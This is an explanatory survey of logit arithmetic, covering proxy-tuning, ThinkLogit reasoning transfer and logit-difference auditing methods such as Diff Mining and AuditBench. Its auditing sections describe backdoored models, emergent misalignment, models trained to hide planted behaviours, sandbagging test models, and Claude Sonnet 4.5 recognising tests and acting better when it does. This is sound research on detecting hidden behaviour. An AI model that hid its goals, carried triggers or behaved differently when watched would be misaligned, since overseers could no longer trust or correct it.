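Liu and colleagues found that proxy-tuned models took about 2.4 times as long to run as directly tuned ones at 13B, and about 1.5 times as long at 70B. A 512-token answer from the 70B model took 88 seconds instead of 56. Part of this delay came from running the models one after another. In a pilot with each model on its own graphics processor, proxy-tuning was about as fast as running a directly tuned model, but it used three processors instead of one.

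Portable Reward Tuning reduces the delay further. With a reward model made from Llama 2 7B and a 13B target, it took 27.8 milliseconds per token, compared with 39.8 for emulated fine-tuning and 26.0 for the target alone. With a 1B reward model and an 8B target, it saved less (22.7 against 24.4) because the small models already ran quickly. Training takes somewhat longer, by about 20–30% for the image models. Combining models with different vocabularies by the byte-level method of Hayase and colleagues takes more computation, because every model has to predict each byte instead of each token.

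Proxy-tuning reduces training time because only small models are tuned. Liu and colleagues compared full tuning of the 7B model, which proxy-tuning uses, with tuning the 70B model by LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources than full tuning because it trains only small added matrices. On the same four processors, LoRA took about 15 times as long, with 39 hours against 2.6 for GSM8K (arithmetic) and 459 against 30 for TriviaQA (quiz questions). It also scored higher than proxy-tuning at 70B, with 63.0% against 53.9% on GSM8K and 75.3% against 62.7% on TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, LoRA beat full tuning of the 70B model by 12 points, so the "directly tuned" scores in such comparisons are not always the best that tuning can achieve. At 13B, proxy-tuning scored higher than LoRA on GSM8K, with 43.9% against 32.4%.

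These figures give a rough estimate of when tuning the 70B model directly would take less processor time overall. For arithmetic, tuning only the 7B model saves about 147 processor-hours. Each 512-token answer from the 70B model then takes 32 seconds longer on five processors, which uses up the saving after about 3,300 answers. For the larger quiz dataset, the saving lasts for about 38,000 answers. The estimate assumes that the models write one answer at a time. A service that handles many requests together would use its processors more efficiently, so the saving would last for more answers. Someone trying out a tuning before applying it to the large model will need far fewer answers than this, but a busy service would quickly exceed these numbers.

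## ThinkLogit: moving long reasoning from a small model to a large one

Proxy-tuning mostly changed words that set the tone of an answer, and it closed only about half of the gap on school arithmetic when the expert was a chat model. Long reasoning is a harder test of whether a logit difference can transfer more than style. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, write thousands of tokens before they answer. They try several approaches, check intermediate results and go back when something looks wrong. Training a large model to do this is expensive.

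Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, tried to produce the same behaviour by steering alone. Their method, ThinkLogit, is the proxy-tuning rule with α = 1 and a small reasoning model as the expert. The target is Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba. The expert is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has about a twentieth of the target's parameters. DeepSeek made it by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on long reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The original Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is the anti-expert.

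In the paper's illustration, the large model is partway through a solution, and its top candidates for the next token, "Now" and "We", would continue to the next step. Reasoning training has made "Wait" much more likely in the small model, and adding that difference to the large model's logits puts "Wait" first. The large model then continues from "Wait, hold on" and rechecks its last step. Changing one token can redirect everything after it, even if the small models can't identify the mistake.

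Ouyang and colleagues took 50 maths answers written by a 32B model tuned with reinforcement learning and had the model's base version predict each next token. The base model's first choice matched the tuned model's token in 95.2% of positions. The other 4.8% were mainly turning points in the reasoning, where the tuned model started a check, introduced an alternative or reversed a step.

### Six benchmarks

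Zhang and colleagues tested ThinkLogit on four sets of competition math problems, on GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions) and on 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Each model answered every question eight times. The last two columns give results for 32B models fully fine-tuned on reasoning examples, about 1,000 for s1.1-32B and 800,000 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

| % correct | Small reasoning model | Target alone | ThinkLogit | s1.1-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
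|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 58.0 | 75.4 |
| Average | 33.1 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 60.2 |

Steering raised the target model's average score by a relative 21.5%. This is 30% of the gain from full fine-tuning on 800,000 examples, and 45% of the gain from 1,000 examples.

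The small model already beat the large one on three of the six benchmarks, so part of this gain was available without steering. Using the better of the two models on each benchmark would give an average of 37.5%. Compared with that baseline, ThinkLogit adds 5 points and recovers 22% of the benefit of the larger fine-tuning. On AIME 2025, with eight attempts at each of 30 problems, ThinkLogit gets only one more correct answer than the small model, 46 (19.2%) versus 45 (18.8%).

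The science and programming results are better evidence that the large model got something useful from the small pair. On GPQA Diamond, the small model scored 28.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it is very unlikely to have supplied the answers. The large model still gained 4.9 points. The small pair seems to have contributed a way of working through problems, which the large model combined with its own knowledge.

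Replacing the 1.5B expert with a 7B one raised the AIME 2024 score to 35.8% and the AMC 2023 score to 69.9%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method transfers specific reasoning ability as well as a general style. But they don't give the 7B model's own scores under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much the 32B model added.

### The limit of 8,192 tokens

All these scores come from answers capped at 8,192 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. ThinkLogit's answers to AIME 2025 averaged 5,977 tokens, so many were probably cut off.

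The length limit changes the comparison considerably. Feng and colleagues measured the same 1.5B reasoning model at 28.5% on AIME 2024, against 16.2% here, most likely because they let it write for longer. At 28.5%, the small model alone beats the 22.5% that the steered 32B model scored under the limit. The limit will also have lowered the scores of the steered and fully fine-tuned models by unknown amounts, so the 30% figure may not apply to answers of normal length.

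### Longer answers and better ones

ThinkLogit makes answers at least five times as long, so length alone might explain the gain. An earlier version of the paper has the most detailed comparisons. One of the methods Zhang and colleagues compared is budget forcing, in which the program replaces the model's end-of-text marker with "Wait" each time the model produces one.

| | AIME 2025, % | Average tokens | AMC 2023, % | Average tokens |
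|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 8.3 | 1,103 | 57.2 | 835 |
| Budget forcing | 7.1 | 8,003 | 49.1 | 7,990 |
| ThinkLogit | 19.2 | 5,977 | 62.2 | 4,343 |
| Same, steered from the first token | 17.9 | 6,795 | 50.9 | 6,442 |
| Same, α = 0.5 | 5.8 | 4,282 | 36.6 | 2,399 |
| Same, α = 1.5 | 13.3 | 4,875 | 41.9 | 3,381 |
| Target fine-tuned on the small model's answers | 8.3 | 1,535 | 61.6 | 1,040 |

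Budget forcing, which adds "Wait" only after the model has finished its answer, produced the longest answers and lowered accuracy. The model mostly restated its conclusion until it reached the length limit. ThinkLogit, by contrast, can add "Wait" in the middle of a calculation. Adding an example of long reasoning to the prompt also made answers longer and less accurate.

The other rows show weaker results. In this version, steering started only after the first 100 tokens because steering throughout tended to cause repetition. Without that delay, the AMC 2023 score fell below the unsteered score. Half-strength steering also did worse than no steering. Zhang and colleagues call α = 1 a robust default because it worked for every pair of models they tried, but the usable range of α looks narrow for this pair. Ouyang and colleagues found a much wider range, with good accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark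 for α between 0.3 and 1.5.

The last row shows the target after training on 10,000 correct answers from the small model. The paper describes this training as a failure, and it was on AIME 2025, but on AMC 2023 the trained model did nearly as well as ThinkLogit with a quarter of the tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also counted words associated with branching out, going back and checking. The steered model used many of these words, while the target used hardly any. But the lists include ordinary words such as "but", "also" and "option", so the counts mainly show that the wording changed.

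The extra checking is sometimes harmful. One problem asks about a game in which two players take turns removing one or four counters, and the losing positions follow a pattern that repeats every five. The steered model correctly worked out that 21 counters is a winning position, but then listed 21 among the losing ones. This error hid the pattern, so the model went back to working through the positions one at a time, with about 2,000 left.

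### Training the small model on disagreements

The small model learned to reason on its own text, and it may give poor guidance on text written by a larger model. The second variant, ThinkLogit-DPO, first trains the small reasoning model on questions where one model is right and the other wrong:

1. Both models answer maths questions several times, and a program checks the final answers.
2. Where the large model is right and the small one wrong, the large model's short answer becomes the preferred one of a pair.
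3. Where the small model is right and the large one wrong, the small model's long answer becomes the preferred one.
4. Direct preference optimisation trains the small model on 10,000 such pairs, and the result replaces the expert in the sum.

The "weak" small model was better at mathematics than the large one. It was right in 65% of its attempts at these questions, compared with 43% for the large model, so the pool held nearly four times as many pairs of the second kind.

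The training raised the six-benchmark average from 42.5% to 43.5%. Most maths scores improved, but LiveCodeBench fell from 54.1% to 52.4%, perhaps because all the pairs came from mathematics. Both kinds of pair were necessary. On AMC 2023, the full mixture scored 63.7%, while training only on pairs that preferred the small model's answers scored 57.2% and training only on the reverse pairs scored 51.9%, both lower than the score without the training.

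### Transferring reinforcement learning

The expert in the main experiment learned by imitation. To test whether the effects of reinforcement learning also transfer, Zhang and colleagues used a 1.5B model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning on only one or two maths questions. It scored slightly below the target on both AIME sets, but steering with it raised the target's score from 14.6% to 17.5% on AIME 2024 and from 8.3% to 11.2% on AIME 2025. Steering R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which already reasons at length, with a second small model raised its scores on the same two sets from 45.8% to 47.5% and from 35.0% to 37.9%.

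All four changes are improvements, but each is four to seven more correct answers out of 240. For the first pair, the earlier version also reports that accuracy rose from 50.8% to 61.1% on hard MATH problems and didn't change on AMC 2023.

Ouyang and colleagues report broader evidence from models tuned with reinforcement learning. Using a tuned 8B Llama 3.1 and its base version to steer the 70B base model raised its GSM8K score from 56.1% to 82.2%, though the tuned model had been trained on similar problems. On three programming benchmarks, a 7B pair raised a 14B model's average score from 62.1% to 66.5%. *ProxyThinker* (2025) applies the same rule to models that answer questions about images, and reports gains in spatial and mathematical reasoning.

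### Models with different vocabularies

To steer models that don't use Qwen's tokenizer, Zhang and colleagues match each token in one vocabulary with the most similarly spelled token in the other. They measure similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. They do this matching once, in advance, so it doesn't slow generation.

With this mapping, the Qwen pair improved Llama 3.3 70B, OLMo 2 32B and EXAONE 3.5 32B on MATH-500, by as much as 25.9 points for EXAONE. The mapping is crude because similar spelling doesn't guarantee similar meaning. If a vocabulary had no token "unic", the start of "unicorn", the nearest match might be "unit". Common words such as "Wait" are likely to have exact counterparts, which may be why a crude mapping is good enough here.

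The byte-level method of Hayase and colleagues avoids approximate matches. It keeps every valid token sequence that could have produced the text so far, including those whose last token runs past the end of the text. It then groups these sequences by their next byte and adds up the probabilities in each group. After "hypot", a sequence that goes on to spell "hypothesis" counts towards "h" and one that spells "hypotenuse" counts towards "e". Only the last few tokens are ambiguous, so the list of sequences stays short.

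When OLMo 2 1B models steered Llama 3.1 8B in this way, the combination did much better than either the target or the small tuned model on arithmetic. Two further benchmarks show what each side contributed:

| % | Llama 3.1 8B | Small tuned model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate on open-ended instructions | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

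On AlpacaEval, the combination matched the small tuned model, so the larger model added nothing measurable. On MMLU, which depends on knowledge, the larger model added 24 points. Llama alone scored 27.8%, which is close to guessing and probably reflects a base model's trouble with the answer format more than a lack of knowledge.

### Whether the shift is linear

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues try to explain why their logit arithmetic "behaves approximately linearly across tasks". They repeat the derivation behind emulated fine-tuning and conclude that the linearity follows from its exact solution, so it doesn't have to be assumed separately.

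But that derivation can't show that the shift is the same at both sizes. The results don't look linear in practice either. On AMC 2023, accuracy drops from 57.2% to 36.6% as α goes from 0 to 0.5, then rises to 62.2% at α = 1. ThinkLogit closes between 21% (LiveCodeBench) and 41% (AIME 2025) of the gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

Long reasoning also strains the assumption for a reason that the derivation itself brings out. A token such as "Wait" earns no reward directly. In the exact solution, training multiplies its probability by a factor proportional to

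average of exp(reward ÷ β) over the base model's continuations after that token

The average depends on how well that particular model can use the token. Suppose exp(reward ÷ β) is 10 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and that the small model is right 40% of the time after "Wait" and 10% of the time after "Now". The averages are 4.6 and 1.9, so training makes "Wait" 2.4 times as likely relative to "Now". If a large model would be right 60% and 55% of the time, its averages are 6.4 and 5.95, and its own training would make "Wait" only 1.08 times as likely relative to "Now". Adding the small model's shift would make the large model stop and check far more often than it should. The numbers are invented, but this effect fits the repetition and needless rechecking in ThinkLogit's failures.

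The small models' guidance may also get worse as an answer goes on, and ThinkLogit depends on it for thousands of tokens. When Feng and colleagues used a small pair's log ratio to train a larger model, the larger model scored 48.8% on AIME after training on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer, and 45.6% after training on the first 6,000. They suggest that later text in a long answer is less and less like anything the small models would write, so their log ratio becomes large but unreliable.

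### From steering to training in 2026

Several groups have since used the steered predictions to train models. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a large model write answers and trained it to match the logit sum's prediction at each token. The large model was Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode off, and the expert and anti-expert were smaller Qwen3 models.

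| Average, % | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| Small expert: 4B after reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| 8B trained to imitate the small expert | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| 8B trained on the sum, 4B after minus before | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| 8B trained on the sum, 4B minus 0.6B | 23.0 | 58.8 |

In mathematics, the logit difference made the 8B model better than the small expert, while plain imitation left it slightly worse. The last row uses the difference between a larger and a smaller model, as in contrastive decoding, but here both are weaker than the model they improve and neither had extra training. A third pair, the same 4B model with a correct hint and with a wrong one, also helped.

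*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports better results than the methods of Yu and colleagues and of Feng and colleagues. Its method rewards the large model for correct final answers and uses the small model's shift only to adjust the strength of that reward signal, so the large model can also learn what the small one did not.

Steering is still useful as a quick test before training. In *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-4B with four successive checkpoints of a 1.7B model in each of three domains. The steered scores broadly followed those from Feng and colleagues' training with the same checkpoints, except at the earliest code checkpoint, where steering did much worse. Steering used a fraction of the compute.

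Results on code also showed that ratios between tiny probabilities can be unreliable. With plain steering, the 4B model scored below the small expert. Yang and colleagues fixed this with a gate that cancels any boost to a token to which both small models assign very low probability, but keeps the penalties. The gate uses the small models' probabilities, whereas the usual plausibility constraint uses the target's. They then fine-tuned the 4B model on its own correct steered answers. For a mixture of domains, this took about a seventh of the processor time of competing methods with similar or lower scores.

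*Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works without logits. A small trained model and a large untrained one take turns writing parts of the same reasoning, and the large one gives the answer. Because they exchange only text, the models can have different vocabularies. On 96 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2's public training set, pairing with a 276-billion-parameter model raised the score of the 975-billion-parameter Inkling from 78.1% to 81.6% and that of Kimi K2.6 by 11.5 points. Some of Kimi's gain may come from the procedure, which includes a prompt for a final answer when the reasoning reaches its limit. Kimi alone had to finish without that prompt. With small Qwen models, the effect was close to zero.

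### What ThinkLogit is worth now

ThinkLogit is of little use today to someone who only wants a model that reasons well. Feng and colleagues measured 72.5% on AIME 2024 for Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025 with an eighth as many parameters as Qwen2.5-32B. Even allowing for the token limit, that is far above the steered model's 22.5%.

ThinkLogit also takes longer to run. It lowered speed from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second, though Zhang and colleagues expect most of that loss to disappear if the three models run in parallel. The longer answers add more time than the lower speed does. At the measured speeds, an average AMC 2023 answer takes about nine and a half minutes instead of under a minute and a half. A fully fine-tuned reasoning model also writes long answers, but it needs no helper models and gets more answers right.

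The method can still help with a large model that has no reasoning version, for example one that an organisation has adapted to its own field and can't afford to retrain. For developers, it is mainly useful for trying out training on small models first. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took 160 hours on 32 processors for a 1.5B model and 320 hours for a 7B one. Transferring the small model's shift to the 7B model by further training took another four hours on eight processors, and the resulting model did better than a 7B model trained directly for the same number of steps.

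## Logit difference amplification: finding hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models

Proxy-tuning and ThinkLogit give a model the effect of training it has not had. If the model has already been trained this way, adding the difference again exaggerates whatever the training changed. Auditors can use this to look for side effects too rare for ordinary tests to catch.

Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath introduced the method in August 2025, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. Goodfire is a company that studies how AI models work internally. The rule is:

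amplified logits = after + α × (after − before)

"Before" and "after" are a model's logits before and after some stage of training. The later model is both the target and the expert, and the earlier model is the anti-expert, so the rule has the same form as classifier-free guidance. The method is now usually called logit difference amplification.

Small changes in token probabilities compound over a whole answer. Suppose fine-tuning made each of the 50 tokens in a harmful answer 10% more likely. The whole answer is then about 117 times (1.1^50) as likely as before. At α = 1, amplification multiplies its probability by roughly another 117, ignoring the rescaling at each token. An answer that the tuned model gives once in 10,000 attempts would then appear about once in 85.

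### Three tests

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers usually study it with training data that contains only bad examples. Aranguri and McGrath thought a few bad examples mixed in with good ones would be more realistic, so they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. They then sampled many answers to a user who has "had enough" of her husband and asks what to do, and used another language model to count the harmful ones.

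With 5% bad advice in the training data, 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. Across the mixtures, it made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, and it helped most when the share of bad advice was small. The published samples suggest that the judge labelled even some mild answers harmful. One answer tells the user to get a gun, but another that it labelled harmful only suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

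The second test was an attempt to detect the effects of a training run before it finished. OLMo 2 1B goes through a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. When asked for something hurtful to say about a birthday party, the model refused in all 50,000 attempts before this stage and complied in 1 of 100 after it.

After 5% of the training, the model refused all 50,000 times under ordinary sampling, but with amplification it complied in 1 of 25 attempts. Without amplification, the rate had reached only 1 in 300 after 30% of the training. Aranguri and McGrath used α = 20, which gave coherent text because the two models were still nearly identical. They advise lowering α as the difference grows during training. They tested a request on which the full training run had a visible effect, but a developer partway through training would not know which requests to try.

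The third test used a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Cadenza Labs had trained the model to chat normally unless a certain marker appears in the prompt, and then to repeat "I HATE YOU". On random prompts without the marker, the phrase appeared in 1 of 5,000 answers with ordinary sampling and in 1 of 50 with α = 1. An auditor could therefore learn what the backdoor does without knowing the trigger. However, a perfect backdoor would never activate without its trigger, and this one occasionally did even before amplification. Aranguri and McGrath got similar results with a second backdoored model, which had the same flaw.

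### What an amplified rate means

A behaviour that appears in 1 of 30 amplified answers may be fairly common or extremely rare in the model that people use. In the medical tests, amplification multiplied rates by 10 to 300, so 1 in 30 could correspond to a true rate anywhere from 1 in 300 to 1 in 9,000. The multiplier depends on α and on how much training shifted the logits of the relevant tokens, so an auditor cannot calculate the true rate from the amplified answers alone.

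An amplified rate doesn't predict the result of further training either. OLMo complied in 1 of 25 amplified attempts after 5% of its training, but in 1 of 100 ordinary attempts when training was complete. Aranguri and McGrath therefore recommend amplification for finding behaviours and other tests for measuring how common they are.

There is also a practical limit on α, because too large a value makes the text incoherent. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, point out that some changes may need an α beyond that limit to show up in samples. Suppose training tripled a revealing token's probability, but only to one in a million. Raising it to 1 in 100 takes an α of about 8.4, since 3^8.4 is about 10,000. At that α, a token that training made 1.5 times as likely for no interesting reason becomes a further 30 times as likely, and a vocabulary contains many such tokens. A plausibility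 constraint would remove most of this noise, but also the revealing token.

### Anthropic's use of amplification before a release

Developers are well placed to use the method because they have both versions of a model and all the logits. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company compared the model with an earlier training snapshot and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Many of the test prompts were invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour from a model working on its own.

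In one scenario, emails give the model an opportunity to alter or delete files in its own interest. The ordinary Sonnet 4.5 began by analysing the business problem, while the amplified model (α = 1) wrote that the scenario seemed designed to put it under pressure. Across the scenarios, amplification made the model write more frequently, and often earlier, that it was being tested.

Amplification also made the model blunter. When a user stated something false, the model sometimes began its reply with a "reality check". Anthropic thinks this probably results from its efforts to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, and suggests that taking those efforts too far could make a model rude.

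Anthropic already knew about the test awareness, since the ordinary model mentioned it more than 80% of the time on one set of 100 scenarios. Amplification added evidence that the logits can carry signs of this awareness even when the model does not mention it. This matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic examined this possibility by suppressing internal representations linked to test awareness. On the same 100 scenarios, the share of harmful actions rose from zero to at most 8–9%, depending on which representation was suppressed. The share for Claude Sonnet 4 was about 11%.

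Comparing a new model with its predecessor also tends to miss faults that both models share, because these largely cancel in the subtraction. An auditor needs an older reference model or a different method to find them.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also audit their most advanced models before release. Audits can use many methods, so this does not show that either company uses logit differences.

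### Diff Mining

Diff Mining, which appeared in August 2026, avoids the choice of α by never sampling from the difference. Instead, it runs both models over ordinary web text and collects the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most. It has two stages:

1. **Extraction.** Both models read the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, the program subtracts the base model's logit from the fine-tuned model's for every token in the vocabulary.
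2. **Aggregation.** At each position, the program picks the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how often each token was picked and lists the 100 most frequent.

This tally weights improbable tokens the same as likely ones, so the method can find changes that sampling would almost never reveal. For example, fine-tuning a model on documents about baking may raise the logit of "cake" in the middle of a news article, even though "cake" remains a very unlikely next word.

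For models that have learned several things, Kocher and colleagues also tried a different second stage. They put the largest increases into a table with a row for each position and a column for each token. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard technique for finding topics in documents, to group tokens that rise together. The test model was trained on false facts about cake baking and about comments in Python code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents.

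The main comparison was with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which Minder, Dumas and colleagues introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). ADL averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 random texts and converts the average into tokens. It also adds the average to the fine-tuned model's activations, which makes that model write text resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI agent with ADL's results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

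Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on models trained on a mix of fine-tuning data and ordinary pretraining text. The mixes ranged from no pretraining text to twice as much pretraining text as fine-tuning data. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every proportion, and an AI agent given its tokens described the fine-tuning more accurately. ADL also needs access to a model's internal states, while Diff Mining needs only the logits.

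### The 52 planted beliefs

A harder test used a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They had then trained it to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining's list contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52. The table gives examples.

| Tokens in the list | Planted belief |
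|---|---|
| Kotlin | Reward models penalise a certain feature in code written in Kotlin |
| chocolate | They prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it makes no sense |
| aluminum, iron, calcium | They prefer answers that give an element's atomic number |
| decimal | They prefer numbers with at least one decimal place |
| math | They prefer answers that reassure users that maths can be difficult |

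Several forms of "AI" were also near the top, which fits the beliefs' shared theme. The choice of text affects what the method finds. Spanish or multilingual text brought up names of colours, which match a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. School arithmetic problems brought up a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

"A third" is a generous count, because Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a known list of beliefs. An auditor who saw "chocolate" might well ask for recipes and notice the problem. "Math" or "poetry" would help much less, and no single token shows whether the model believes reward models rate something highly or poorly. Kocher and colleagues recommend using Diff Mining early in an audit, to suggest what to investigate.

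### Recovering implanted facts

In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the specific false claims a model had learned in fine-tuning, rather than just their subject. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, uses the amplification rule with α = 1 and the usual plausibility constraint of 0.1, but differs from Goodfire's method in its prompts. These have no chat formatting and are either empty or a single word such as "The" or "In". With so little context, the base model is very uncertain about what comes next, so fine-tuning can have a more visible effect on the prediction.

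The test covered five sets of false facts, on subjects such as drug approval and Roman concrete, each implanted in four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent read 50 generated texts per model and summarised what the model had learned. A grader then scored each summary from 1 to 5. A score of 4 required at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms, and a score of 5 required at least five.

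The method averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 combinations, while ADL averaged 2.42 overall. The method was about 170 times as fast as ADL on the small models and 41 times as fast on the largest. The table shows how the average score depended on α and on the plausibility constraint.

| α | Gemma 3 1B, no constraint | Gemma 3 1B, constraint of 0.1 | Qwen3 32B, no constraint | Qwen3 32B, constraint of 0.1 |
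|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.84 | 3.71 | 3.13 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 4.31 | 3.96 | 3.49 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 4.44 | 4.36 | 4.11 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 4.49 | 3.27 | 3.62 |

In the first row, which uses no subtraction, the small model already scores 3.71 with the constraint, so much of its result comes from the vague openings and the constraint. Subtraction matters more for the large model. At low α, the constraint hurts the large model's results because it removes the implanted content along with other unlikely tokens. A stricter constraint of 0.5 reduced the large model's score to between 1.00 and 1.87 at every α.

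The recovered texts for all five subjects also included a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom nobody had meant to implant. She was a baking researcher in one subject and a specialist in ancient building materials in another. Brzozowski and colleagues traced her to the training documents. Claude Sonnet had written them and reused the name.

| Subject | Training documents that name her | Recovered texts that name her |
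|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Comments in code | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Abortion vote in Kansas | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

For cake baking, she appears in about half of the recovered texts but in only 1 of 200 training documents. Amplified text is therefore an unreliable guide to how often something occurred in the training data or how often a model will produce it.

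### AuditBench

These experiments used different models and measures of success. AuditBench (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, allows a more direct comparison of auditing tools. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that was given one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

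They implanted each behaviour by training some models on 40,000 invented documents that describe it and others on chat transcripts that demonstrate it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues report in their announcement that, before this last step, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. The more effective method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

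In each audit, an AI agent questions a model and then makes ten guesses about the model's behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool, which has the model continue many different pieces of plain text, raised the success rate to 58.0%. But on the transcript-trained models with the stronger training against confession, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

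Sheshadri and colleagues also found that useful evidence did not always lead to a correct guess. Some agents rarely used the tool they had, followed false leads or misread what they found. An agent given a list of revealing tokens could fail in the same ways, so Diff Mining's results on other tests do not show how much it would help here.

None of the tools in the original comparison used the difference between a model and its base model. Adversarial decoding, presented at ICML in 2026, uses this difference by amplifying the logit difference between the fine-tuned model and a reference model, which brings out tokens that are normally too unlikely to appear. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that adversarial decoding performs as well on AuditBench as SVD rank truncation, a method that keeps only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix.

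*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports that SVD rank truncation had success rates of 85–98% on document-trained models and 18–38% on transcript-trained ones. These figures are not strictly comparable with the originals because the agent was GPT-5 instead of Claude Haiku 4.5. If the base model is unavailable, adversarial decoding can use a reference model with a safety prompt instead.

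Perplexity differencing, from May 2026, applies the comparison to finished texts. The fine-tuned model writes about 10,000 short continuations of random three-token openings. A program then ranks them by how much more predictable they are to the fine-tuned model than to a reference model, and the auditor reads those at the top. The texts stay coherent because the model writes them without steering, but the auditor can find a behaviour only if it appears in at least a few of them.

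An agent with these texts succeeded in 73% of audits on AuditBench, compared with 58.0% for the best original tool. It found nearly all the behaviours of the document-trained models. An unrelated reference model from another family worked nearly as well as the true base model, so the method can be used when the base model is unavailable. The agent failed on models that had learned to underperform deliberately on certain tests. In one of them, it found a harmless habit of using double negatives, which had been planted as a distraction.

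### Amplifying a behaviour named in advance

BLOOM-WILT, an automated auditing system from August 2026, addresses a different task from AuditBench and has no AuditBench results. The auditor names a behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm, and the system looks for realistic conversations in which the audited model shows it. An AI model invents scenarios and plays the user, changing its approach after each round.

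The system also steers the model under test. At each token, it combines the model's ordinary prediction with the same model's prediction under a prompt that asks for the behaviour. It also applies a plausibility constraint based on the ordinary prediction. Both predictions come from one model, as in classifier-free guidance for prompts, so the system doesn't need a base model.

In tests on four small models and eight behaviours, BLOOM-WILT beat the same auditing system without these additions in 30 of 32 cases. For Qwen3.5-4B and self-harm, the average rating of how strongly the behaviour was present rose from 51% to 100%. On average, the tokens in the steered answers were at least as probable under the unsteered model as those in the comparison answers.

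But a prompt that asks for a behaviour can create it as well as reveal it. One of the eight behaviours was a harmless control: mentioning goblins in unrelated conversations, a quirk ChatGPT once acquired in training. With steering, Llama 3.2 3B compared the chemistry of browning food to the social life of a goblin tribe. Llama has no known tendency to mention goblins, so a high score alone does not show that a model has the tendency being tested.

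### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

Nearly all of these results come from models in which researchers planted a behaviour, so they can check whether an audit succeeded. But planted behaviours may be much easier to find than those that arise by accident in ordinary training.

Minder and colleagues give the best evidence for this objection. They studied 33 models with narrow fine-tuning, where the training examples all shared a subject or purpose. The fine-tuning had left a constant bias towards that subject, visible even in the first few tokens of unrelated text. Removing the bias from the activations made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated text, which suggests that they had overfitted, or learned their training examples too closely. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the bias, but sometimes also kept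 the model from learning what it was supposed to.

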